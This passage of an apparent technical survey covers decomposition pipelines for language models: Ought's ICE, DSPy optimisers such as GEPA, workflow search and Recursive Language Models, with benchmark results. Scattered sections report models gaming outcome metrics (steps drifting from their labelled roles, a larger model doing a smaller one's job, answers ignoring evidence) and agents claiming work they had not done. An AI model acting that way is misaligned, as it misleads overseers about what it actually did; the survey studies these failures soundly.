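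Ought stopped most of its work before anyone could test these ideas at scale. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company, sold its intellectual property to that company and transferred most of its staff there. An independent board decided to sell, and one of its three members was Paul Christiano, who had defined HCH. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, but said Ought might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

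ICE is still available as open-source software, and its repository was updated as late as April 2025. Other developers built *langchain visualizer*, which adapts ICE's trace viewer for LangChain, a widely used library for building programs around language models.

Elicit's product has since moved in the direction Ought predicted. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who had both worked on iterated decomposition, said that Elicit used to take every literature review through a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting data and writing. In spring 2025 they began rebuilding it around agents. A model now writes a short program for each task in a small language that Elicit designed, with instructions such as screening a set of papers and then extracting data from them. Ordinary software runs the program, so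 every paper gets the same treatment, even when there are thousands.

This design lets the model choose the split at run time but keeps the parts that developers wrote. Stuhlmüller explained the need for it with an informal test in which research agents were told to analyse about 100 papers and, when questioned, said they hadn't. The anecdote is weak evidence because Elicit sells a remedy for this problem, but a trace would have exposed the failure before anyone had to ask. Stuhlmüller also said that all the models are now trained on outcomes, and that it was still an open question whether to deal with the resulting failures by checking the process or the output.

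## DSPy pipelines, where the structure is fixed and the prompts are optimised

Ought's developers improved a recipe by reading traces and rewriting the steps that failed. DSPy, an open-source Python library that began at Stanford, automates most of this rewriting. A developer still writes the decomposition, but only has to state what each step takes in and returns. An *optimiser* then tries different prompts for the steps and keeps the ones that give the best score on the pipeline's final answers.

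In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) offered pipelines with a fixed structure and optimised prompts as an alternative to long hand-written prompts. They compared writing such prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand, and warned that a prompt developed for one model or pipeline may not work well in another.

### Signatures, modules and optimisers

A *signature* names a step's inputs and outputs, as in `question -> answer`. Developers can add an instruction but usually don't. DSPy builds the prompt from the field names, so `english_document -> french_translation` becomes a request to translate.

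A *module* determines how the model carries out a signature. `Predict` prompts the model for the output directly, while `ChainOfThought` has the model write out its reasoning first. The developer connects modules with ordinary Python code, which can include loops and conditions.

The optimiser can change which model a module uses, the wording of its instructions and the worked examples in its prompt. In 2023, Khattab and colleagues concentrated on the examples. Their basic optimiser works as follows:

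1. It runs the pipeline, or a stronger "teacher" pipeline, on some training questions.
2. It scores each final answer with a *metric* that the developer chose, such as an exact match with the correct answer.
3. If the answer passes, it saves the inputs and outputs of every step in that run. Otherwise it discards the run.
4. It adds the saved inputs and outputs to the prompts of the same steps as worked examples.

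A more thorough version builds several sets of examples this way and keeps the set with the best score.

The developer needs correct answers to the main questions, but not to the steps, so they can rearrange a pipeline without labelling new data. *ADOPT* (2025) notes that labels for single steps are hard to get, because later steps process their outputs before the final result appears. But DSPy's method treats every step in a successful run as a good example, even if the step did its own job badly.

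### A pipeline with two searches

HotpotQA is a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Khattab and colleagues wrote a short pipeline for it:

1. The model reads the question and any passages found so far, and writes a search query.
2. A search engine returns three passages, which the program adds to the collection.
3. The program repeats steps 1 and 2 once.
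4. The model reads the question and all the passages, and writes an answer.

The developers wrote the two signatures, `context, question -> search_query` and `context, question -> answer`, and chose `ChainOfThought` for both. They set the number of searches and passages, and supplied the metric and 200 training questions. The optimiser produced the worked examples, including the queries and the reasoning behind them.

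Some of these queries are good and others are poor. One question asked for the birth year of the author of a documentary series on the Victorians. The model identified the author as Jeremy Paxman and searched for "Jeremy Paxman birth year". Another question asked when the first of the novels covered by an official guide to *The Twilight Saga* came out. The model searched for "When was the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels published?" This query omits the name Twilight, and its description also fits another series in the passages already found. The run probably passed because the pipeline had already found a passage about Twilight. The optimiser then used this poor query as an example of how to write queries.

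The scores are now only of historical interest, but they show how much the pipeline's performance depended on the optimiser. GPT-3.5 answered 31.5% of the test questions correctly without searching, and 31.2% with the two-search pipeline and randomly chosen examples. The pipeline reached 39.6% with the optimiser's examples, so the human-written structure improved GPT-3.5's score only when combined with them. Llama 2 13B, a weaker model, improved from 21.8% to 31.3% with the structure alone, and the optimiser raised this to 36.4%.

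### GEPA

Newer optimisers also rewrite the instructions. In *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe an optimiser that has a language model read traces of failures and write better prompts, much as Ought's developers did by hand. Besides a metric, it uses a feedback function that returns written comments. For HotpotQA, these comments list the relevant articles the pipeline still hasn't found at each stage.

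GEPA works as follows:

1. It divides the available questions into a feedback set and a selection set, with 150 and 300 questions for HotpotQA. It starts a pool containing only the original pipeline, and scores this on the selection set.
2. It picks a version of the pipeline from the pool.
3. It picks one step of that version, taking the steps in turn, and runs the whole pipeline on three feedback questions.
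4. A language model reads the step's current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt for the step.
5. GEPA runs the changed version on the same three questions. If the average score has improved, it scores the version on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the change.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its allowance of runs, then returns the version with the best average score on the selection set.

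In step 2, GEPA doesn't simply pick the version with the best average. It first drops any version that another version matches on every question and beats on at least one. It then picks version *k* with probability

P(*k*) = *f*(*k*) / Σⱼ *f*(*j*),

where *f*(*k*) is the number of questions on which version *k* has the best score so far, including ties. A version with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it handles some questions better than the others do. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 points for always improving the top version. In one run, the simpler rule found a single good change and spent the rest of its allowance failing to improve on it.

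Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an older DSPy optimiser that chooses instructions and worked examples together, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, six tasks | Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini, six tasks | GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 42.3 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 43.3 | not tested | not tested |
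| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 62.3 | 65.2 | 69.0 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on each task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100, most of them to score new versions rather than to learn from mistakes. GRPO did better on one task, competition mathematics, where it scored 38 and GEPA scored 32. Optimising for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86. Both models are small and well behind current ones, so the differences between the methods matter more than the scores.

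### Whether a step still does what its label says

The developer decides which steps exist and how they connect, and an optimiser chooses their prompts to raise the final score. Nothing requires a step labelled "search query" to produce a good search query, or a summary to stick to its source text, unless the developer builds a check for this into the metric.

Khattab and colleagues found a mild case in experiments on school mathematics problems. One program used `Predict` with the signature `question -> answer`, which was supposed to make the model answer without writing out its reasoning. After two rounds of optimisation, the answer field in the worked examples contained whole calculations instead of just answers. The examples were accepted because the metric checked only the last number. GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the development questions with these examples, up from 33% with randomly chosen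 ones.

Agrawal and colleagues published the prompts for a HotpotQA pipeline with four model steps, each of which started with a one-line prompt. The first step summarises the passages from an initial search, and the second writes a new query. The third summarises the new passages, and the last answers the question. In GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini:

- The prompt for the first summary still asks for a summary, and warns the model not to give a final answer.
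- The query prompt still asks for a query, but with much better advice. If the summary gives the population of a parish and the question is about the wider region, for example, the model should search for the region.
- The prompt for the second summary hasn't changed.
- The answer prompt tells the model to treat the summaries as "primary but not sole evidence" and to use its own knowledge when they seem incomplete or wrong.

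A trace from this pipeline could contain two accurate summaries followed by an answer that comes from neither. In the version for Qwen3 8B, the second summary could also contain information that isn't in the passages, because its prompt tells the model to fill gaps in them from its own knowledge.

MIPROv2 produced a clearer case in one of its worked examples for the first summary step. The question was where the architectural style of a church in Bologna originated. The summary gave Florence as the answer, although none of the seven passages mentions Florence. The model had answered from memory before the second search, and the optimiser made this an example for the step to follow.

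These cases show that the problem occurs, but not how often. The starting prompts contained no instruction to rely only on the passages, so the model didn't break an explicit rule.

The most direct measurements come from *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026), which trained the models' weights with reinforcement learning instead of optimising their prompts. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one pipeline, a 7-billion-parameter model split questions into subquestions for a much smaller model to answer. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of subquestions that contained the correct answer also rose, from 14% to 60%, so the small model often only had to copy it.

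In the other pipeline, a model answered yes-or-no questions from a passage found by a search. Cao and colleagues tested whether the model was using the passage by swapping in one that implied the opposite answer, such as one placing Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California. The model's answers matched the altered passage 86% of the time before reinforcement learning and 54% afterwards. A model that ignored the passages would have matched them about 51% of the time.

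Cao and colleagues then added a penalty to keep each model in its role. For each possible next token *v* after the text *h*, they measured how much the prompt describing the role changes the token's probability:

*u*(*h*, *v*) = log *p*(*v* | *h*, role prompt) − log *p*(*v* | *h*, neutral prompt).

The penalty grows as these values move away from what they were before training, ignoring any shift that affects all tokens equally. The model can still get better at the task, but the role prompt has to keep influencing it in the same way. The penalty removed 86% of the accuracy gain in the subquestion pipeline. Cao and colleagues concluded that most of the gain had come from the larger model doing the smaller one's job. The penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning, although their analysis of the training updates suggests that this wasn't its main effect. They had also deliberately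 chosen a very weak second model, which increased the reward for having the larger model take over its work.

They name DSPy among the methods that leave room for this problem, but they didn't test it. One advantage of prompt optimisers here is that a developer can read what they changed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cautions that the effects of small wording changes may still be hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, set GEPA to lower a model's score by adding distracting text to its instructions for competition mathematics. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 76% to 10%. The model had mostly copied the placeholder "final answer" from the instructions instead of filling in a number. A developer reading that prompt would have noticed the odd trivia, but probably wouldn't have guessed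 its effect.

Developers can guard against some of these changes through the metric. Khattab and colleagues give an example of a metric that accepts an answer only if it is correct and appears in one of the retrieved passages. Such checks cover only the problems the developer thought of. *Optimas* (2025) gives every component its own score, but trains these scores to agree with the final one, so a step that improves the final result is rewarded whether or not it does its stated job. In the same experiments, GPT-4o's judgements of the components' outputs were close to random guessing.

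### Searching for the whole pipeline

The final score also determines which steps exist in automated workflow search, which settles the whole pipeline before deployment. ADAS builds on an archive of its own earlier pipelines, and *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a linear search in which each proposal follows from the last. *BayesFlow* (2026) attributes ADAS's inefficiency partly to this archive, which fills up with irrelevant information as the search goes on.

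AFlow represents a pipeline as a graph in which the nodes are calls to a model and the connections are code, including conditions, loops and parallel branches. It explores possible graphs using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs:

1. It picks an earlier pipeline, favouring those with good scores but sometimes trying others.
2. A model proposes a change to it.
3. The program runs the changed pipeline on sample tasks and scores the results.
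4. It records the score, which affects which pipelines it picks next.

GEPA could only change the wording of the four steps in the HotpotQA pipeline, but a search like this could add a fifth step or remove the second retrieval.

Newer methods differ mainly in what they let the search change. *FlowBot* (2026) searches only simple chains of calls, but re-optimises a chain's prompts each time it edits the steps. *FlowScout* (2026) includes calls to outside tools and uses records of past attempts to guide the search. *AgentFactory* (2026) adjusts the models' parameters along with the pipeline, and outperforms methods that search over pipelines alone.

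A pipeline found by search can be harder to interpret than one written in DSPy. When a DSPy step drifts from its intended task, the developer can detect the change by comparing the step's output with its signature. In a searched pipeline, a model also wrote the labels, so a step called "verify" may never have verified anything. The search does still produce a single finished program, which the developer can read and test before anyone uses it.

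### Recursive Language Models in DSPy

DSPy now also includes a module for Recursive Language Models, in which the model decides how to split the task as it works. Khattab co-wrote both the DSPy and Recursive Language Models papers. DSPy's *RLM* documentation page labels the module experimental and recommends it for inputs too large or messy for one prompt, and for cases where "you want the model to decide how to decompose the problem".

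The module takes the same signatures as `Predict` or `ChainOfThought`, so a developer can switch to it by editing one line. For example, the developer of the HotpotQA pipeline could keep the two fixed searches and let the model choose how to split up the work of answering from the passages. By default, the module limits the model to 20 rounds of writing code and 50 sub-calls per run.

GEPA and MIPROv2 can also optimise this module, including the instructions that guide how the model explores its input and makes sub-calls. The final score can then influence both how the model splits a question and what each step does.

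## Recursive Language Models, where the model writes its own splits

Zhang and colleagues designed Recursive Language Models (RLMs) for prompts too long for a single call. DSPy implements them in its RLM module. To the user, an RLM looks like an ordinary model that accepts text of any length. Internally, one model call, the *root model*, receives the user's task and directs the others. It writes code that splits the text and sends pieces of it to further calls.

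### The algorithm

The root model works in a *REPL*, an interactive programming session in which a model writes code, runs it and sees the result. A run goes as follows:

1. The program starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt in it as a variable.
2. It adds a function that lets code in the session call a model with a new prompt.
3. It gives the root model a short description of the stored prompt, with its length, its first few words and how to read parts of it.
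4. The root model writes some code.
5. The session runs the code and keeps any variables that the code creates.
6. The program adds the code to the root model's history, along with the length and the beginning of anything the code printed.
7. If the code has set a variable named `Final`, the program returns its value as the answer. Otherwise it goes back to step 4.

Steps 3 and 6 keep the root model's context short. If the context window holds *K* tokens and each round adds at most *c*, the root model gets about *K*/*c* rounds. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens a round, that is 136 rounds, but the code in each round can make any number of sub-calls.

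The developer sets a maximum depth. At depth 0 the root model has the session but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1 its sub-calls go to an ordinary model, which answers directly. At depth 2 a sub-call can start another RLM with a session of its own. Within that limit, the root model decides how many sub-calls to make and what to put in them.

### Calls made from code

Earlier systems also let a model delegate, but the model usually had to write out each subtask. To label a list of 3,182 questions, such a model would have to write 3,182 requests, and it would reach its output limit long before finishing. An RLM can instead write a loop of a few lines that sends each question to a sub-call. Adding a second loop inside the first to cover every pair of questions would be no harder, though few people would want to pay for the resulting calls, which number about five million.

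The answer can also be longer than anything the model could write in a single output. The code collects the replies in a variable, which the program returns as the answer, so the text never has to pass through the root model.

The main experiments don't isolate the effect of making calls from code. One baseline, the CodeAct agent, could also make sub-calls from code, but it had the whole prompt in its context. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) offers a closer comparison, between an RLM and a coding agent called Pi. Pi keeps the long text in a file, as an RLM keeps it in a variable, and it can delegate, but each delegation is a separate tool request. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the RLM averaged 46.1 across eight sets of long tasks and Pi averaged 34.9. The gap was widest on questions about a large collection of real-estate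 documents (48.4 for the RLM, 26.2 for Pi) and next widest on tasks such as grouping entries or finding contradictions. Pi did better on one of the eight sets, and the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Results with GPT-5

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report results on four main tasks:

- **CodeQA** has multiple-choice questions about software repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens.
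- **BrowseComp-Plus** has 150 research questions, each with a collection of 1,000 documents, only a few of which matter.
- **OOLONG** has 50 questions about lists of 131,000 tokens. Each entry belongs to a category such as "location" or "human being", but the list doesn't give the categories, so the model has to work them out and count them.
- **OOLONG-Pairs** has 20 questions about lists of 32,000 tokens. The model must name every pair of users whose entries meet some condition.

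GPT-5 was the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also ran on GPT-5.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising when the context fills up | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
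| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. The task was fairly easy for systems that could search the documents while keeping them outside the window. OpenCode scored highest, and the RLM scored 88.0 without sub-calls.

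Sub-calls mattered much more on OOLONG. Ordinary code can't determine whether the answer to a question is a place or a person, so without sub-calls the root model used keyword rules and did worse than GPT-5 reading the list directly. With sub-calls it scored 56.0, four points more than OpenCode, or about two questions out of 50.

The largest differences were on OOLONG-Pairs, but most of the improvement over GPT-5 alone came without sub-calls. Some answers contain thousands of pairs, which code can easily assemble into a list. OpenCode can also run code, but it may have done badly because it had to write out the final list itself. Sub-calls added 14 points, and increasing the depth from 1 to 3 added another 18, though on only 20 questions.

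Qwen3-Coder, a large open-weight model, benefited less. Its CodeQA score was highest, at 66.0, with no sub-calls, and fell to 56.0, 54.0 and 44.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.0 but cut its OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Its average over the four tasks stayed between 41 and 44 at every depth.

RLM costs vary a lot between runs. The typical run with GPT-5 cost less than a direct call, but a few very long runs raised the average above the cost of a direct call. On BrowseComp-Plus, the depth-1 RLM cost an average of $0.99 per question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question just to read all the documents, if they had fit in its context window.

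Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested RLMs with two other open-weight models and found that the method often hurt performance. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 by itself, 60.0 as a depth-1 RLM and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7 in the same three settings. The zero is misleading, because Wang found that DeepSeek had worked out the answers but written long explanations instead of using the required format. Some of Kimi's errors were also about format, as it returned code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

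Wang also tested a simple search for a number planted in a long text. DeepSeek alone was always right and took 3.6 seconds on average. The RLM at depth 2 was right 70% of the time and took nearly six minutes. One question asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, and the RLM replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the exact scores mean little, but the extra time is far too large to be due to chance.

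### How the models split their inputs

The root model usually starts by printing the first few lines of the text, counting the rest and checking the layout. Its next step depends on the task.

If only a small part of the text matters, the model often filters by keyword. One BrowseComp-Plus question asked who had won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew, without naming the stew or the town. GPT-5 searched the 1,000 documents for "festival" and "beauty pageant", and also for "dinengdeng", "bagoong" and "La Union", which weren't in the question. It had guessed the dish and the region from its own knowledge. The search found a promising document, and a sub-call extracted the winner's name from it. Two more sub-calls checked the name, and the model answered correctly at a cost of eight cents.

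A fixed program that ran the question on every document would have needed 1,000 calls. GPT-5 needed three because it had some knowledge of Filipino food. The checks were fairly weak. One reread the same document and the other only extracted the name from the reply, so neither would have detected the error if the model had picked the wrong festival.

When the whole text matters, the model divides it into chunks. On one OOLONG-Pairs task, Qwen3-Coder had a list of 787 questions from various users and had to find every pair of users who had each asked at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. It sent the questions to sub-calls in batches of 100 for labelling. Ordinary code then picked out the 131 users who qualified and looped over them to list all 8,515 pairs. The model used sub-calls only for labelling, the one step that required judgement.

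That run still failed. The full list was in a variable after the first round, but Qwen3-Coder kept checking it, then redid the whole procedure with new sub-calls five times. It finally wrote a wrong answer of its own instead of returning the stored list. It had tried to return the list earlier, but the program didn't accept the attempt. Zhang and colleagues found this way of returning answers generally brittle, and models sometimes submitted a plan as their final answer.

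A split can also leave out part of the work. Another question asked which of two labels was more common in a list of 3,182 entries, with instructions not to estimate. The counting code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from Qwen3-Coder's run covers at most 1,000 entries, though the final answer happened to be right.

Qwen3-Coder also made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, even in runs that succeeded. At depth 1 only the root model writes code, but at greater depths the sub-calls write code too and make the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think this is why deeper recursion didn't help Qwen3-Coder overall.

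### What the developer still supplies

The root model doesn't start from nothing. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every task, recommends working out a chunking strategy, querying a model on each chunk, saving the replies and combining them with a final query. It suggests putting about ten documents in each sub-call, and "strongly" encourages the model to use sub-calls as much as possible. It also contains four pieces of example code:

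- The first asks a sub-call to look for a magic number in the first 10,000 characters.
- The second goes through a book section by section and passes notes forward from each call to the next.
- The third cuts the text into ten parts, puts the same question to each, and has a final call combine the answers.
- The fourth splits a document at its headings, summarises each section and answers from the summaries, much like OpenAI's book-summarising program.

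Some of the splits that models chose closely resemble these examples. Given a question about a 900,000-token repository, GPT-5 used a slightly changed version of the third example. It divided the code into parts, used a sub-call to look for clues in each, and passed the clues to one more call for the answer.

Zhang and colleagues varied the sample runs in GPT-5's prompt on OOLONG and classified the first split the model tried each time. Including sample runs improved both the first split and the final score, even when they came from an unrelated task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but that split still affected the result. More explicit advice on how to split also raised scores on a separate test of long reasoning.

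Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompt for GPT-5, and it didn't transfer well to Qwen3-Coder. The prompt encouraged sub-calls, and Qwen3-Coder launched thousands of them on basic tasks. The researchers added a warning that sub-calls are expensive, with an example that sends out 1,000 lines in groups of five. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls in the OOLONG runs it got right. GPT-5 needed only around ten for a simple task in the runs that the researchers compared in detail.

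A developer can supply less than this. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a prompt that lets the model decide how to decompose the task, what to extract and how many sub-agents to start. But the prompt also includes sample code that starts one sub-agent for each piece of the input and gathers the results.

The model chooses the split, but the developer influences the choice through the examples, the depth limit and the advice on how much to delegate. The developer has less control than in a fixed program. Zhang and colleagues used the same GPT-5 prompt for all four tasks, apart from extra instructions at greater depths, and it doesn't mention festivals or pairs of users. GPT-5 could ignore the chunking examples, and did when a keyword search looked quicker.

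### Training a model to direct its own recursion

Most of these models had no training in how to run an RLM. In a first attempt at such training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 samples from Qwen3-Coder's runs on unrelated tasks. Its RLM scores rose by a median of 28%, and its runs became more than three times faster. They trained it only for the root model's role, reasoning that a sub-call is an ordinary question and that the hard part is knowing when and how to make one.

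Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained the whole tree instead, with one model acting at every node. The reward for a node with task *X* is

R(*X*) = *s*(*X*) + λ × (the average of *s* over the subtasks that *X* hands out),

where *s* runs from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and the second term is zero if the node doesn't delegate. The average keeps a node from earning more just by starting more sub-agents.

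When Gandhi and colleagues trained on long game transcripts, they set λ to 0.4 and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each sub-agent had done its task. A node that solved its task alone would get 1, and one that solved it with the help of successful sub-agents would get 1.4. A node that failed while its sub-agents succeeded would still get 0.4. This is a form of process supervision, but it scores how well the subtasks were done, not whether they were the right ones to set. A node could in principle earn the bonus by delegating an easy task unnecessarily. Gandhi and colleagues recommend the bonus only for models that start out delegating too little.

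They set λ to 0 for a crafting game in which making one item may require making several others first. They trained a small model on recipes four to six levels deep, and it then solved harder ones using up to ten levels of delegation. Wang's poor results at depth 2 may therefore be due more to the models' lack of training than to recursion.

Rewarding the final result doesn't always teach a model to delegate. When Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on short tasks, its average score on the eight sets of long tasks rose from 15.3 to 22.3. But the model learned to rely more on ordinary code, and the share of runs with at least one sub-call fell from 49.5% to 35.8%.

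Training a model on worked examples produced a larger change. For each of the eight sets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate sample tasks, proposed a program for solving them, and then wrote practice tasks that the same program would solve. An RLM worked through these with the program as a hint, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 of the successful runs, along with a smaller set of sub-agent runs. The resulting model, RLM-27B, delegated in 97.4% of its runs, up from 43.2%, and took about a third as many rounds. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5.

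RLM-27B still writes its split after seeing the task. But a stronger model had already worked out a good strategy for each kind of task in the test, so part of the choice of how to split the task was made before the run, as in automated workflow search.

Prompting alone did not get RLM-27B to use deeper recursion well, but training did. In the test, tasks came in chains of four, and solving one task unlocked the next. RLM-27B completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked in a single session. When the prompt suggested handing the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM after each success, it completed only 47.2%. After training on examples of these handoffs, it completed 77.5%.

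### A version with explicit calls and returns

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a simpler system without a programming session. The model writes text until it produces either a call, which is a question between two special markers, or a return, which is an answer between two others. A call pauses the current context and opens a new one containing only the question. A return closes the new context and copies only the answer back to the paused one.

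Let *f*(*x*) be what the model has written, starting from context *x*, when it reaches a call or a return. The system's answer R(*x*) follows two rules:

- If *f*(*x*) ends by returning *a*, then R(*x*) = *a*.
- If *f*(*x*) is some text *y* followed by a call with question *q*, then R(*x*) = R(*y* + R(*q*)), where + joins two pieces of text.

Under the second rule, the model gets the answer to *q* and resumes where it stopped, so its next question can depend on that answer. It makes each call by writing out the question, which is the method RLMs were meant to improve on.

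Yang and colleagues prove that if each context holds *S* tokens, enough to fit the input, a suitable recursive model can solve any problem that a computer can solve in 2^O(*S*) steps. A system that keeps everything in one context can solve only problems that need memory of about size *S*, even if it summarises as it goes. Most computer scientists believe this is a strictly smaller class of problems. The advantage depends on deep recursion, because with a fixed limit on depth the recursive model is guaranteed to solve only the problems that a single-context system can solve by summarising.

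The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. The construction may need exponentially many levels of recursion and may repeat a lot of work. Recursion doesn't shorten the text that a call has to process, so the theorem doesn't address the problem RLMs were built for, which is input too long for any single context. RLMs handle such input by using code to split it.

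In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that ask whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of conditions. The model tries a value for one variable, calls itself on the simpler puzzle that remains, and tries the opposite value if that fails. It got 64% of the hard puzzles right after training only on easier ones, while GPT-4o and other much larger models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The larger models had no special training, so the comparison favours the small one. The researchers generated the training examples with a standard search procedure, so the model had learned a human-written way of splitting, although it decided on each call during the run. The same was true of the model that imitated a script in OpenAI's 2018 experiments.

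Separate contexts can also affect what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same worked solutions in two formats. One model was given the whole solution so far, and the other was given only the current subproblem. With enough data, both did well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the full-context model's accuracy fell sharply, while the other model stayed accurate. The full-context model could learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in the training problems, but the other model was never given those values. ICE recipes can also give each step only the text it needs, so this benefit doesn't depend on the model choosing the split.

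## Experiments that change only who chooses the split

An RLM differs from most fixed programs in who chooses the split, where it keeps the text, and how it makes sub-calls, so a better score could come from any of these. Isolating the effect of the model's choice of split requires holding the rest of the system constant. Several experiments from 2026 come close, but none holds everything else constant.

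### λ-RLM

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes λ-RLM, which stores the prompt in a programming session and makes recursive sub-calls, as an RLM does, but its model writes no code. Developers built the programs in advance from *combinators*, small pre-written program parts. For example, Split cuts a text into equal parts, Map applies the same operation to every part, Filter keeps the parts that meet a condition, and Reduce merges the results.

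A run goes as follows:

1. The program stores the prompt and gives the model its length and first 500 characters.
2. The model picks one of six task types: search, classify, aggregate, pairwise, summarise or multi-hop, which means combining facts from several places.
3. If the whole prompt fits in the context window, the program sends it to the model in one call and returns the reply.
4. Otherwise a planner, which is ordinary code, looks up the combining rule for that type. It also sets how many parts to cut the text into at each level, *k*, and the largest piece that the model will receive, τ.
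5. The program cuts up the text, puts each small piece to the model and combines the replies.

If the user asks which of two labels is more common in a long list, the model should pick the task type "aggregate". It then counts the labels in each piece, and ordinary code adds up the counts. The model decides nothing about how the run is organised except the task type, so λ-RLM amounts to six fixed programs with a model choosing among them.

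Let M(*P*) be the model's answer to a text *P* in a single call, and ⊕ the combining rule. The system's answer R(*P*) follows two rules:

- If *P* has at most τ tokens, R(*P*) = M(*P*).
- Otherwise, R(*P*) = R(*P*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ R(*P*ₖ), where *P*₁ to *P*ₖ are equal parts of *P*.

The Y-combinator of the title is a construction from lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, that lets an unnamed function call itself. It builds the recursion into the program, so the model does not decide whether to call itself.

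These rules fix the number of calls in advance. Each level of splitting multiplies the number of pieces by *k*, so a text of *n* tokens needs

*d* = ⌈logₖ(*n*/τ)⌉

levels, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the total number of calls is

*N* = *k*^*d* + 1.

With 128,000 tokens, pieces of at most 8,000 and *k* = 2, *n*/τ is 16, so the program halves the text four times. This gives 16 pieces and 17 calls, one for each piece and one to pick the task type. With 130,000 tokens, the program needs a fifth round of halving, which raises the total to 33 calls.

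Some of Roy and colleagues' plans depart from this count, which they present as exact. The plans for summarising and multi-hop questions use the model to combine replies, which adds calls, and the search plan drops pieces that look irrelevant, which removes calls. For the other three task types, a developer knows the number of calls before the run, and an overseer can check the run against it.

An RLM can at least have a known maximum cost. Liu (2026) proves in *λ_A* that a model-directed loop limited to *n* steps, with one call per step, costs at most *n* times its most expensive call. An RLM's code can make many calls in one round, so it also needs a limit on sub-calls. DSPy's module sets both limits by default, allowing a maximum of about 70 calls.

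### Results on nine models

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with an ordinary RLM on nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The four tasks were OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs, CodeQA and S-NIAH (a search for one planted item in a long text). Inputs ran from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, except in CodeQA, whose repositories are often much larger. λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of the 36 comparisons.

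| Models | Comparisons won by λ-RLM | RLM, average score | λ-RLM, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (7 or 8 billion parameters) | 12 of 12 | 12.3 | 32.5 |
| Medium (Qwen3-32B, Llama 70B, Mixtral 8x22B) | 11 of 12 | 31.9 | 48.4 |
| Strong (Qwen3-235B, Llama 405B, Codestral 22B) | 6 of 12 | 47.6 | 53.8 |

λ-RLM was also three to six times faster, depending on the task, because it ran one prepared program while the RLM often went through 5 to 12 rounds of writing code.

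Codestral is a small model that specialises in programming, so "strong" here partly means good at writing code. Leaving it out doesn't change the pattern, since λ-RLM and the RLM each won four comparisons with the two large models. With Llama 405B, the RLM did better on three of the four tasks. λ-RLM's slightly higher average with that model, 57.9 against 55.3, comes entirely from OOLONG-Pairs.

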